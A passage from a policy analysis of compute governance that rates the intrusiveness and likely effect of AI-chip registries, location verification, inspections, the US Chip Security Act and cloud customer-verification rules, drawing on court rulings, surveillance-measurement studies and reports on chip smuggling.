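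The Court of Justice of the European Union set the conditions in *La Quadrature du Net and Others* (2024). The retained data must not allow precise conclusions about a person's private life. Providers can ensure this by keeping identities, IP addresses and traffic data in "genuinely watertight" separation. France's anti-piracy authority may use an IP address only to identify a suspect, and its officials may not follow that person's browsing. When someone infringes copyright repeatedly, a court or independent body must give approval before officials link the person's identity to the titles of the works. An independent body must also inspect the system regularly.

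La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) calls the ruling a major U-turn that allows mass surveillance of the internet. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* doubts that internet providers separate their data as the court requires and warns that governments may keep their retention laws and ignore this requirement. A safeguard should therefore lower a measure's rating only if someone checks that it works.

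These judgments protect individuals' private lives, and most large compute customers are companies, so they apply to compute only by analogy. They still support the order in the first row, where identity alone ranks well below a detailed record of activity. They also show that combining records can be more intrusive than holding each one separately. A chip registry, a customer file and a log of power use may each rate low or middle for what they reveal, but together they could show which firm trained a large model, where and when. A regulator therefore has to know which other files exist before it can rate how easily others could reuse a given file.

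### Two attempts to put numbers on intrusion

Some researchers have tried to measure intrusiveness more finely than legal categories do. In *Rating the Intrusiveness of Law Enforcement Searches and Seizures*, Slobogin and Schumacher (1993) asked 217 people to rate 50 police techniques, most of them from US Supreme Court cases. The respondents were 79 undergraduates in California, 52 law students and 25 local residents in Florida, and 61 law students in Melbourne.

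The ratings often conflicted with the Supreme Court's view of which expectations of privacy are reasonable. Taking the ratings seriously could mean requiring warrants in a number of non-emergency situations where police don't currently need them. A companion article, *Reasonable Expectations of Privacy and Autonomy in Fourth Amendment Cases*, raises the question of what part such research should play in constitutional rules. A later empirical study, *Quantifying Katz*, also recommends that judges use such research.

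But the Florida residents and law students gave higher ratings than the undergraduates and the Australian law students, and younger people were less likely than older ones to find the techniques intrusive. Only 25 of the 217 respondents came from the general public. Choosing whom to ask would also be a problem for a survey about compute oversight. Cloud customers know what their usage records reveal, but they have a stake in the result. Patients whose records train a hospital's model also have a stake, and few of them will know what a chip registry is.

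The Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law in Freiburg avoided this problem by taking its criteria from court decisions. Its "surveillance barometer", built for the German government, rates the legal powers of police, prosecutors and intelligence services. The Max Planck Society's *What is the current state of Germany's security laws?* (2025) says the team assessed more than 3,200 powers and placed most of them in the middle range of severity.

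*How to Design a Surveillance Barometer Model for the Regular Monitoring* sets out the method, which uses 18 criteria drawn from the case law of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Nine determine how severe a surveillance power is and nine how well the law limits it. The paper rates each criterion from 1 to 10 and gives it a weight. In the severity score, the sensitivity of the information has a weight of 10 out of 31, the potential effect on third parties 4, the maximum duration 3 and the aim of the surveillance 1.

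The final intensity score is S − S × 0.15 × M/10, where S is the severity and M is the strength of the safeguards. Safeguards can reduce a score by at most 15 per cent, so a power with a severity of 8 and perfect safeguards would still score 6.8. The designers set this cap because without it, a covert search of someone's computer, which has many safeguards under German law, might score about the same as a routine request for subscriber details. The actual scores ranged from about 3.1 to 7.3, with a mean of 5.3.

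The barometer supports several of the seven dimensions, since it also rates the sensitivity of the information, the effect on third parties and the duration. It does not rate whether a measure creates new security weaknesses or stops lawful activity. Those omissions are reasonable for powers to collect information, but they would exclude the main objections to on-chip enforcement.

The designers also planned to multiply each intensity score by a frequency score, to capture the burden on society as a whole. German police very rarely search a computer remotely, for example, whereas the monitoring of financial data affects nearly everyone. But most authorities could not supply usable figures, and some still compile their annual counts by going through paper files. *Monitoring*, from the German technology news site heise online, adds that the intelligence services refused to provide any figures,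 citing secrecy. It concludes that the study could not determine whether Germany has become a surveillance society.

heise online also found a technical mistake. The study assumed that an IP address leads to a single connection, although internet providers often put many customers behind one address. A rating can go wrong in the same way for compute if it counts a cloud account as one party when the account serves a thousand users.

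Gerson (2022), in *Wunsch und Wirklichkeit einer sog. „Überwachungsgesamtrechnung"*, raised a more basic doubt about adding up restrictions of liberty before the study began. The weights are also open to dispute, because the judges behind the case law disagree. When the Constitutional Court ruled on the retention of telecommunications data in 2010, the majority called the interference "particularly serious", while one dissenting judge thought it minor. The barometer's designers reasonably see this as a reason for measurable criteria, but people who disagree about severity can disagree just as much about the weights.

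### A simple estimate of risk reduction

The barometer measures burdens and leaves out benefits, although the legal scholar Marcus Löffelmann has proposed a similar scale that would count both. For compute oversight, a rough estimate of the benefit needs four quantities:

- c, the share of the relevant compute that the measure covers;
- d, the chance of detecting a violation on that compute;
- a, the chance that detection leads to effective action;
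- m, the share of violations on covered compute that would move to uncovered channels.

If nobody changed their behaviour, the measure would stop a share c × d × a of violations. Subtracting what moves elsewhere gives

R = c × d × a − (c × d × a × m) = c × d × a × (1 − m).

Suppose developers plan 100 large undeclared training runs, spread evenly over the relevant compute. A monitoring scheme covers 80 per cent of that compute, so it reaches 80 of the runs. Developers move a quarter of these, 20 runs, to chips the scheme does not cover. The scheme detects 80 per cent of the remaining 60, which is 48. The regulator acts effectively on a quarter of those, so the scheme stops 12 of the 100 runs.

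If the regulator bought a perfect detector, it would find all 60 runs and stop 15. If it kept the old detector and acted on half of its findings, it would stop 24. A scheme that detected half of the runs and led to action on 80 per cent of those would also stop 24. If the regulator never acted, it would stop no runs, however many it detected.

The agency may fail to act effectively because it has too few investigators, the chips are in a country that will not cooperate, or the fine is less than the run is worth. A quarterly report might also reveal our firm's 90-day run only after the model exists. Monthly reports would leave more time to act but create a more detailed record.

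Evasion can reduce any of the first three factors as well as raise m. Lu notes that developers could split a large project into jobs below the reporting threshold, hide behind shell companies, or buy accounts that a provider has already verified. Lu also describes a trade-off between what is easy to measure and what best indicates danger. Chip-hours are easy to count but don't show whether a model is harmful.

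The formula treats all violations as equally dangerous, although the runs that move elsewhere may be the most dangerous. It also leaves out deterrence. Some developers may abandon their plans when they expect to be caught, so the formula can underrate a measure with strong enforcement. R should count only what a measure adds to existing controls.

Small uncertainties in the factors can make the result very uncertain. If each of the four figures in the example could be ten percentage points higher or lower, the scheme might stop about 5 to 24 runs out of 100. A regulator that publishes only the central figure of 12 leaves out this range, which a court would need to know.

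### Comparing profiles without adding them up

A total intrusion score would make comparisons easy, but it can depend on arbitrary choices. Two invented measures, customer reports and a licence switch, illustrate this. Under customer reports, providers send a regulator monthly figures for each customer. This measure rates middle on six dimensions and low on stopping lawful activity. Under a licence switch, the chip checks a licence and sends no reports. This measure rates low on the five dimensions about information but high on security weakness and on stopping lawful activity.

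| How the ratings become numbers | Customer reports | Licence switch | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low = 1, middle = 2, high = 3 | 13 | 11 | Licence switch |
| Low = 1, middle = 2, high = 5 | 13 | 15 | Customer reports |
| 1, 2 and 3, with the last two dimensions counted double | 16 | 17 | Customer reports |

Every row uses the same ratings. These rank high as worse than middle and middle as worse than low, but they don't measure by how much, so they give no reason to prefer one scoring over another. Someone who wanted the licence switch could choose the scoring in the first row and present the result as if it followed from arithmetic alone.

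The German barometer shows a similar problem with real data. Federal surveillance powers have a below-average intensity score, but their combined score is more than twice that of the states. Anyone comparing how much the two levels of government intrude has to choose between the average, which describes a typical power, and the sum, which reflects how many powers there are.

Comparing measures by dominance avoids these choices. One measure dominates another on intrusion if it is no worse on any dimension and better on at least one. For example, a yearly total of a provider's chip-hours dominates the monthly customer reports because it reveals less, keeps a coarser record and is harder to reuse, and is no worse on the other four dimensions. The total is therefore less intrusive under any set of positive weights. If it also achieved the goal at least as well, the customer reports would be unnecessary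 in Alexy's sense. However, the total cannot help trace a harmful job to a customer.

Often neither measure dominates, as with the customer reports and the licence switch. The regulator can then try to make one of them less burdensome. If providers kept the customer figures themselves and released them only on a court order, the rating for who holds the record would fall from middle to low. If the licence switch only blocked new jobs, it could no longer halt one in progress. Changes like these won't always make one measure dominate, but they reduce the burden whichever measure the regulator picks.

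If two measures would both achieve the goal, the regulator has to decide which burden is worse. It should name the dimensions on which its choice does worse and explain why that is acceptable, so that a court or legislature can disagree with a specific judgement. It can also test several weightings proposed by the people affected. If the same measure is less burdensome under all of them, the disagreement about weights doesn't affect the decision.

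Where the weightings give different answers, it makes sense to consider whether the harm can be undone. A firm whose training run is stopped by mistake loses time and money but can usually resume from a saved copy, whereas leaked model weights cannot be made secret again. That favours a brief, reversible stop over broad access to content, but the preference would not extend to a switch whose stolen key could be used to shut down thousands of machines at a hospital or a power company.

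## Chip registries and location checks

A chip registry works much like a register of land or vehicles, in which owners report any change. Such a list is fairly easy to keep but harder to make accurate, because a smuggler can easily file a false address. Most of the dispute about registries is therefore over how to check them.

### From first sale to scrap

A registry needs a reliable way to tell chips apart. Designers already give chips serial numbers, but smugglers often relabel hardware before shipping it on. A secret cryptographic key inside the chip is harder to fake. The chip uses the key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm which chip signed it. Modern AI chips can already prove their identity this way, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

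In our example, Nvidia would register each of the 5,000 H100s at its first sale and name the buyer. If that buyer resold the chips to the compute provider, both sides would confirm the transfer, since a smuggler could otherwise invent a buyer and blame it for whatever happened next. Each new owner would also have to say who ultimately controls it, which makes shell companies harder to use. The provider would then enter the data centre's address and report any later move, but not the rental to our firm. When a chip broke down for good, the provider would close its entry, ideally with proof, because an owner could claim that a chip sent abroad had been destroyed.

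How much harm the registry can do depends largely on who may query it. If it were public, journalists and researchers could spot false entries, but thieves and foreign spies could use it to locate every large cluster. A narrower design would answer one question at a time. For example, a customs officer who found an H100 in a crate could enter its identifier and learn only whether the chip was allowed to be there.

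### Who keeps the record

Chip designers' sales files already contain part of the record. Using them is the least intrusive option because nobody new receives the information. But the files often trace chips only as far as a distributor or server maker, and designers earn money from sales they ought to question.

At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neocloud" customers (newer cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Eastland reports that the software can track processors' locations for US government audits. Nvidia will also keep checking customers' sites after delivery, according to Профиль's *Nvidia объявила об усилении контроля за использованием своих чипов*. Both steps are company policy, so Nvidia could drop them when political pressure eases.

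A government can legally require resellers to report to a national register and can punish false entries. US export law also still applies to a chip after it leaves the country, so an American register could cover resale between two foreign companies.

An international register could track chips that no single country's export law covers, which would help hold rival states to agreed limits. But each government would have to reveal its computing capacity to the others and decide how to handle military sites. The register would add little to efforts to catch smugglers, because a country that receives smuggled chips has no reason to report them. A national register is less restrictive and probably more effective for that purpose.

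### Random inspections

An inspector could check a register by counting every chip in a data centre, but a random sample usually does nearly as well. Suppose a fraction f of the listed chips is missing. A chip chosen at random is present with probability 1 − f, so n such chips are all present with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one gap is therefore

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 1 per cent of the chips in a 5,000-chip cluster are missing (50 chips) and an inspector checks for 300 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one missing is about 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent. The true chance is slightly higher because the inspector never checks for the same chip twice.

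A sample of 300 chips would also be enough at a site with 100,000, because the size of the site hardly affects the chance of finding a gap. That chance depends much more on the share of chips that are missing. If only one chip in a thousand is missing, an inspector who samples 300 will find a gap about 26 per cent of the time, and would need to sample about 3,000 to get back to 95 per cent.

Smugglers rarely take only one chip in a hundred. Erich Grunewald, a compute governance researcher quoted by Transformer, says they usually import chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia through a shell company or distributor, then relabel them and send them to China. A single shipment can contain 10,000 chips. If all the chips are gone, an inspector can see that at a glance, so the difficulty is choosing which room to inspect.

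Suppose 20 of 400 registered sites are empty. An inspector who visits 60 at random has a better than 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty site, but will find only three on average. Random inspection can prove that a register is unreliable while missing most of the diversion. Visits guided by tips or suspicious records would find more of it.

The calculation also assumes that the owner can't prepare. With a week's notice, a dishonest owner could borrow chips to fill the racks, although checking the chips' cryptographic identities would expose the substitutes.

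An inspector checking that chips are present also sees how the owner has built its cluster, what cooling and networking it uses, and perhaps other tenants' equipment. But visits are rare, and the inspector doesn't need to log in to a machine or see what it is computing.

### Timed signals

A location check can also be done remotely. A landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message over the internet. The chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip takes a time t, the chip's distance D from the server is therefore limited:

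D ≤ 200,000 × t ÷ 2.

If a reply arrives after 2 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 1 millisecond travelling each way, so a chip connected by fibre is within 200 kilometres. It is probably closer, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to answer. Extra delay, whether accidental or deliberate, can only make the chip look farther away, so a smuggler cannot make a chip in China appear to be next to a server in Malaysia. Radio signals travel about 50 per cent faster than light in fibre, so a cautious regulator would allow for 300 kilometres.

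That precision is usually enough for export controls. Kuala Lumpur is roughly 2,000 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, so a chip that replies to a server there over fibre in under 20 milliseconds, round trip, can't be on the mainland. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the border, so ruling out the mainland for a chip there would require a faster reply or a better-placed server. Satellite positioning would be more exact, but its signals don't reach well into data centres and are easy to fake. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), finds timed signals the most promising approach and recommends combining them with a central registry.

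A regulator can treat a fast reply to a location check as evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow reply or no reply is only a reason to ask questions, because the chip may be in China, but it may also be on a congested network, under repair or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet for security.

The method also fails if somebody steals the chip's key. A smuggler could put the key in another device near the landmark server, and that device would answer promptly while the real chip worked in China. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its key. They propose identifying chips by hardware fingerprints instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. A regulator could rely on fingerprinting only if it worked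 about as well across a very large number of chips.

Timed signals reveal little about the owner if the software does nothing else. The exchange gives the server a chip's identity, network address and rough distance, but not the data the chip is processing. Frequent checks would also show when a cluster is switched on or off. A weekly check would avoid most of that and usually be enough, since it takes days to move a rack of servers abroad and install it.

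### CSET's comparison of location checks

The most thorough recent assessment of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They judged each method by four criteria, roughly defined here: verifiability (whether an outsider can confirm the result), accuracy (how closely it places the chip), security (how well it withstands cheating) and repeatability (how often a regulator can run it).

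CSET found timed signals and physical inspections to be the most feasible methods. It considers signals more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections and mail-in inspections. Signals also cost less than physical inspections and scale better as the number of chips grows. CSET therefore suggests using signals to generate leads and sending inspectors to investigate them.

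They describe the overall cost as "feasible but non-trivial". Transformer cites IAPS research suggesting that the firmware update might cost less than $1 million, and that the system would need 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The higher figure is about a fifth of what our firm pays for its 90-day rental. These estimates don't include inspections or staff to follow up suspicious replies.

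CSET is more cautious about the benefits of location checks than many supporters of tracking. It expects the checks to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but finds significant shortcomings that limit their net value and have received too little attention. These shortcomings are a good reason to adopt the checks in stages, as CSET recommends. At first, each responsible company would choose its own method, so that industry could develop and test several. After a trial period, BIS could require the best of them or continue to let companies choose.

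CSET recommends that one body know where each chip should be and report when it is somewhere else, even after several changes of owner. That body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, would in effect run a central registry. If the duty passed from owner to owner instead, the last honest owner could truthfully say that it had sold the chip, and nobody would have to trace it further.

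CSET also proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer running them could lose a customer by reporting a missing chip. An independent operator would also help protect privacy, because foreign companies' chips would not have to send replies directly to a US agency. The operator could keep the routine replies and pass on only the failures.

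### How many chips go missing

CSET says that smugglers indisputably divert chips, including to China, but that the number is unknown. The available figures come from journalists, prosecutors and politicians, and measure different things.

- A Financial Times investigation found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months, according to Transformer.
- Bloomberg reported on a deal that sent more than 8,000 AI chips worth $300 million to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company over six months, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* relates.
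- The office of Republican senator Mike Rounds says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.
- Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant and "a drop in the ocean" beside the capacity China already has, Infobae reports.

The Russian deal works out to about $37,500 per chip. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 27,000 chips, enough for more than five clusters like the one our firm rents. That is a lot for one developer, though small compared with all the compute in China. Both sides had an interest in the numbers, since Rounds was promoting a bill against smuggling and Nvidia was defending its sales.

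The criminal cases add little precision, because indictments are allegations and cover only the people investigators have found. The three people charged in March 2026 are accused of a conspiracy worth billions of dollars, but prosecutors have not necessarily counted that value of chips in China. In November 2025 the Justice Department indicted three Chinese nationals for allegedly smuggling chips to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable.

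US authorities are also investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and major Nvidia customer, which says it complies with export law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce Department agents had looked into the company for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies, until 23 November 2026. The government suspected Megaspeed long before listing it, so a faster location check might not have made much difference in this case.

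### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would turn location checks into a legal duty. As introduced in May 2025, in Rep. Huizenga's office's *Chip Security Act* (2025), it defined a "chip security mechanism" only as a software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026 by 42 votes to none, as The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records. In June the bill's Republican sponsor, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a version for the annual defence bill that names three ways to check a chip:

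- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic attestations that every chip is accounted for, from a company that is based in the United States, belongs to one that is, or counts as reliable in the Commerce Secretary's judgement;
- timed signals through a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.

The Secretary may also accept other mechanisms, or combinations, that show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip to a country of concern. The Secretary, not the chip's owner, chooses among all of these, and the requirements may vary by region and company.

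The deadlines are long. The Secretary would report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the duty might not apply until the end of 2027. Rehman (2026), a blogger who says she has no legal experience, critiques the committee's text in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. She says the original bill allowed 180 days, calculates that improved mechanisms might take about four years, and objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The arithmetic of sampling supports her objection about audits.

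Huizenga's June version is softer than the committee's in some respects. The committee's version required the final rule to include a duty to report chips whose location the mechanism could not confirm, while the June version says only that the rule "may" include one. The June version also lets the Secretary, under certain conditions, waive any requirement that unduly burdens US competitiveness.

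The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking duties were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congressman Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him that of course they could do it, but they never put this in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. Nvidia's later decision to require tracking software from some customers is better evidence, and makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend. That decision does not show whether the software would withstand a determined smuggler.

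The industry also fears that foreign buyers will distrust American chips. Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, notes that China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia in summer 2025 over claims that its chips could report their location and be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that its chips have a remote shutdown switch. Such distrust evidently doesn't depend on a tracking law, but a law could make it worse.

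Supporters reply that the bill rules out the features buyers fear most. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill explicitly forbids kill switches and backdoors. The June text is weaker, saying only that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence or any change to the hardware. It does not bar the Secretary from requiring them, and another clause preserves the Secretary's enforcement powers under other laws.

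Hoefer objects instead that a chip's location doesn't reveal who benefits from it. A processor in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. He is right, and this is a reason not to rely on location checks to keep barred customers from renting compute, but the checks can still help find chips in barred places.

In November the Senate's version of the defence bill already contained the Act, and the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the version congressional leaders agreed to attach to the final package had changed very little. In early December the negotiators had not yet published their text, so the menu, deadlines and waiver in the June version could still change.

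### Choosing from the menu

Attestation is the mildest of the three named options, since the owner checks its own chips and sends a statement. Whether it is adequate depends on who signs. A large American cloud company that runs its own data centre in Malaysia has staff on site and much to lose from a false statement. A statement from a shell company is worthless, because the smuggler would be signing it. The June text addresses this by restricting who may attest and requiring US-based companies that do so to show that they keep continuous, secure control of the chips.

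For a lesser-known owner, the government needs evidence that doesn't depend on the owner's honesty. Signals provide it without anyone entering the building, but they require software on the chip and a network connection. Audits need neither, so they also work at offline data centres, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out. A sensible rule would be to accept attestations from companies with a good record, use signals for most others, and send inspectors when a site is offline or a check fails.

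The Secretary's power to vary the requirements makes such a rule possible, but the June text doesn't mandate it. It calls for mechanisms that are effective, feasible and cost-effective, but not for the least intrusive of those that would work. CSET's trial period, in which each company chooses its own method, comes closer to the least-restrictive-means test. A company usually knows which method would disrupt its business least, and the government loses nothing if every option is adequate.

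Two milder measures are not among the options. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), quoting Reuters, reports that US authorities have secretly placed trackers in selected chip shipments that they considered at high risk of diversion. Rounds's bill, which the Senate has passed, would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that result from their information. Neither measure places a duty on owners who have done nothing suspicious. But trackers work only if officials choose the right shipments, and rewards work only if insiders come forward, so these measures can't show that most exported chips are where they should be. The Secretary's assessment should still measure how much diversion they catch, and credit location checks only with what they would catch beyond that.

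How much the aim matters also depends on export policy. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Location checks would do nothing about chips that are allowed to be in China. The case for tracking is stronger for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which Washington still bars from sale to Chinese buyers.

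### Intrusion profile and risk reduction

The ratings below assume a national register with restricted access, short-notice inspections and signals sent about once a week.

| Dimension | Registry alone | With inspections | With timed signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reveals | Low to middle | Middle | Low to middle |
| Uninvolved parties covered | Low to middle | Low to middle | Low to middle |
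| Detail and continuity | Low | Low | Middle |
| Who holds the record | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Ease of reuse | Middle | Middle | Middle |
| Security weakness | Middle | Middle | Middle to high |
| Can stop lawful activity | Low | Low | Low |

The registry lists owners but not the people who rent from them, which puts it between low and middle on the first two dimensions. Without legal limits on queries, its ease of reuse would rise to high. Rehman, for example, wants to require Commerce to keep a record of exported chips, which the bill makes optional, partly because the record could help verify a future treaty. Verifying a treaty may be a good purpose, but it is a different one and would need its own justification. Location signals carry a greater security risk because they put the same software on many chips, so one flaw could affect them all. Software that can only answer a location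 request would stay near the middle rating.

The registry alone is the least intrusive of the three versions on every dimension, so it would be the right choice if it worked by itself. It may be enough for learning how much compute lawful owners hold, but it would catch almost no smugglers because nobody would check for false entries. Inspections and location signals both provide that check, and neither is less intrusive than the other on every dimension.

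Invented figures can show how far the checks might reduce diversion. Suppose smugglers plan 100 diversions. A rule on new exports covers 70, since it leaves out chips already installed abroad and chips bought inside the United States. Smugglers move a fifth of those 70 to uncovered channels, which leaves 56. Inspectors who visit 15 per cent of sites would find about 8. If the government acts effectively on a quarter of its findings, it would stop 2. With location signals that detect 80 per cent, it would find about 45 and stop about 11. If it acted effectively on half of those findings, it would stop about 22.

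A failed check is hard to act on because the chips have usually gone by then. The Act would not disable them, and China won't send them back. The government can still refuse the buyer's next licence, prosecute the people involved and warn other sellers. These steps work better against an established company than against a shell company that has already disappeared.

The budget for enforcement also looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version would require ten extra staff at BIS to write rules, process licences, identify unlicensed exporters and prepare reports, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The office expects very few additional people or companies to face penalties. It also estimates that companies' costs would be below the $214 million threshold for private mandates, but this excludes the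 cost of the security mechanisms, because conditions on an export licence don't count as mandates.

If the register held a million chips and 1 per cent of them failed to respond in a given week, a staff of ten would have 10,000 cases to explain, most of them caused by repairs and network faults. They would need a way to decide which cases to investigate first. A single unresponsive chip can wait for the next check, but if 5,000 chips at one address stop responding together and the owner can't explain it, someone should visit that day.

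## Cloud customer verification

Customer verification requires compute providers to find out who is renting their chips. This addresses a gap in chip registries, whose entries can all be correct while a barred company uses the chips from abroad. For example, a customer in Shanghai can log in to hardware that stays at its registered address in Malaysia.

Banks have checked their customers for decades to hinder money laundering. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) urged the US government to require similar checks by companies that provide AI compute. The checks would cover only customers who use enough compute to train a leading model, whereas banks identify everyone who opens an account.

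### The procedure, applied to one firm

For the firm that rents 5,000 H100s for 90 days, the checks would run roughly as follows.

1. The provider works out whether the order is large enough to count. It bills by the chip-hour, so it can convert hours into FLOP without looking at the job.
2. The firm supplies its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and a list of its directors and senior managers. The provider compares these with government registries.
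3. The provider traces the owners. Egan and Heim borrow a US Treasury definition, under which a beneficial owner is anyone who substantially controls a company or owns at least 25 per cent of it, directly or indirectly. If a Singapore holding company owns 60 per cent of our firm, and an investor in Shenzhen owns half of the holding company, her indirect share is 30 per cent. The provider then needs her date of birth, nationality, home address and identity number.
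4. The provider looks for all these names on sanctions lists and on the Entity List.
5. The firm says in broad terms what the compute is for and, where relevant, gives details of anyone it will sublet to.
6. The provider keeps a record of the decision, including any refusal, for later investigations.
7. During the rental, the provider watches for larger orders or use that doesn't fit the stated purpose, and asks more questions if it finds them.
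8. If the firm matches a high-risk profile that the government has defined, the provider reports it. If the law bars the firm, the provider refuses the order.

A provider can't easily tell whether a customer crosses the compute threshold, because it knows how many chip-hours the customer uses but not how efficiently. Egan and Heim would initially set the threshold at the compute used to train models such as GPT-4, about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Our example firm's 10.8 million chip-hours come to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the chips' peak speed, nearly twice the threshold, but 1.2 × 10²⁵ at 30 per cent of peak, well below it. The regulator therefore has to fix a rate for converting chip-hours to FLOP, which determines whether the firm is covered. Using peak speed would be simpler and harder to dispute, but it would mean checking some customers whose actual compute is below the threshold.

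A customer may also cross the threshold partway through a job. Egan and Heim suggest warning customers at, for example, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, so that the checks are complete in time, and cutting off any customer who reaches it before they are. They expect few such cases, because most customers use either far less compute than a frontier developer or about as much, and anyone who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team in advance.

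The threshold would have covered only a few models in 2023. Egan and Heim want government and industry to review the threshold regularly because compute budgets and algorithms keep changing.

### What providers already know

Providers' billing records already show how many chips a customer rents, what type and for how long. Providers usually also know how the chips are networked, because the customer specifies it in the order.

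Cloud providers know less about who the customer is. When the Commerce Department asked in 2021 how cloud companies identify customers, respondents said there was no uniform practice, though most companies took an email address and a payment method. A provider will look more closely at a customer placing a $60 million order, at least to make sure it can pay. For such a customer, a verification requirement would mainly add ownership records, which the firm should already have because its bank asks for them.

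The statement of purpose is much harder to check. A customer can claim to be running a chatbot and train a model instead, and confidential computing may prevent the provider from looking. Verification alone therefore documents the customer without confirming its stated purpose. Inferring what the customer really runs is a separate measure, workload classification.

Egan and Heim still prefer verification to a ban on renting chips to Chinese companies, which a bill in Congress proposed in July 2023. Exported chips can't be recovered, but a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses and end the rental at any time. They also fear a ban would push Chinese customers towards domestic chips and rival cloud providers. They would restrict only companies on the Entity List at first, and use what the checks reveal to decide whether to go further.

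### The 2024 proposal: every foreign customer

The first detailed American design, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), had a different purpose. It aimed to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, attacking a target and moving to new servers before anyone could identify them. It covered "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented servers on which customers can run their own software and store data. This includes both a small server rented to host a website and the servers a company rents to train a language model.

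The proposal set no minimum size, so American providers would have had to verify every foreign customer and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. They would have had to collect information including names, payment details and IP addresses. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) adds that each provider would have needed a written, risk-based programme that covered beneficial owners. Americans were formally exempt, but a provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking every customer for some information.

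Providers would also have had to report certain training runs. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the duty applied when a provider knew of a transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity, and wilful blindness counted as knowledge. Baker Botts quotes the definition of such a model, which included help with social engineering and disinformation. Almost any capable language model can help to write a fraudulent email, so the practical limit on the duty would have come from technical conditions that the Commerce Secretary was to set later.

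Commenters had raised many of the objections before the proposal appeared. The department received 21 comments on an early notice in 2021, and most respondents expected any such rule to burden providers. Some argued that skilled attackers would get around identity checks. Others warned that the Secretary's proposed power to restrict accounts, for a single foreign person or a whole country, would drive business to foreign clouds. Several wanted the rule limited to the products that attackers use most.

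The department answered part of this by allowing providers an exemption from the identity duty if they showed that they followed good security practices against abuse of their servers. Under the least-restrictive-means test, the exemption is a milder alternative built into the rule, since a provider that keeps attackers out by other means has less need to collect every customer's identity documents. Some respondents opposed any exemption because they thought it would defeat the rule's purpose.

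Commerce had not issued a final rule when the Biden administration left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the training-run reports. The basis for the identity checks, an order he had signed in January 2021, remained in place.

### The November 2026 rule: checks through the supply of chips

The newer design, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls customer access through hardware exports. Since 19 November, it has required suppliers to have an export licence if they know that a data centre will serve Chinese or other barred companies above 12 million TPP. Comments close on 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

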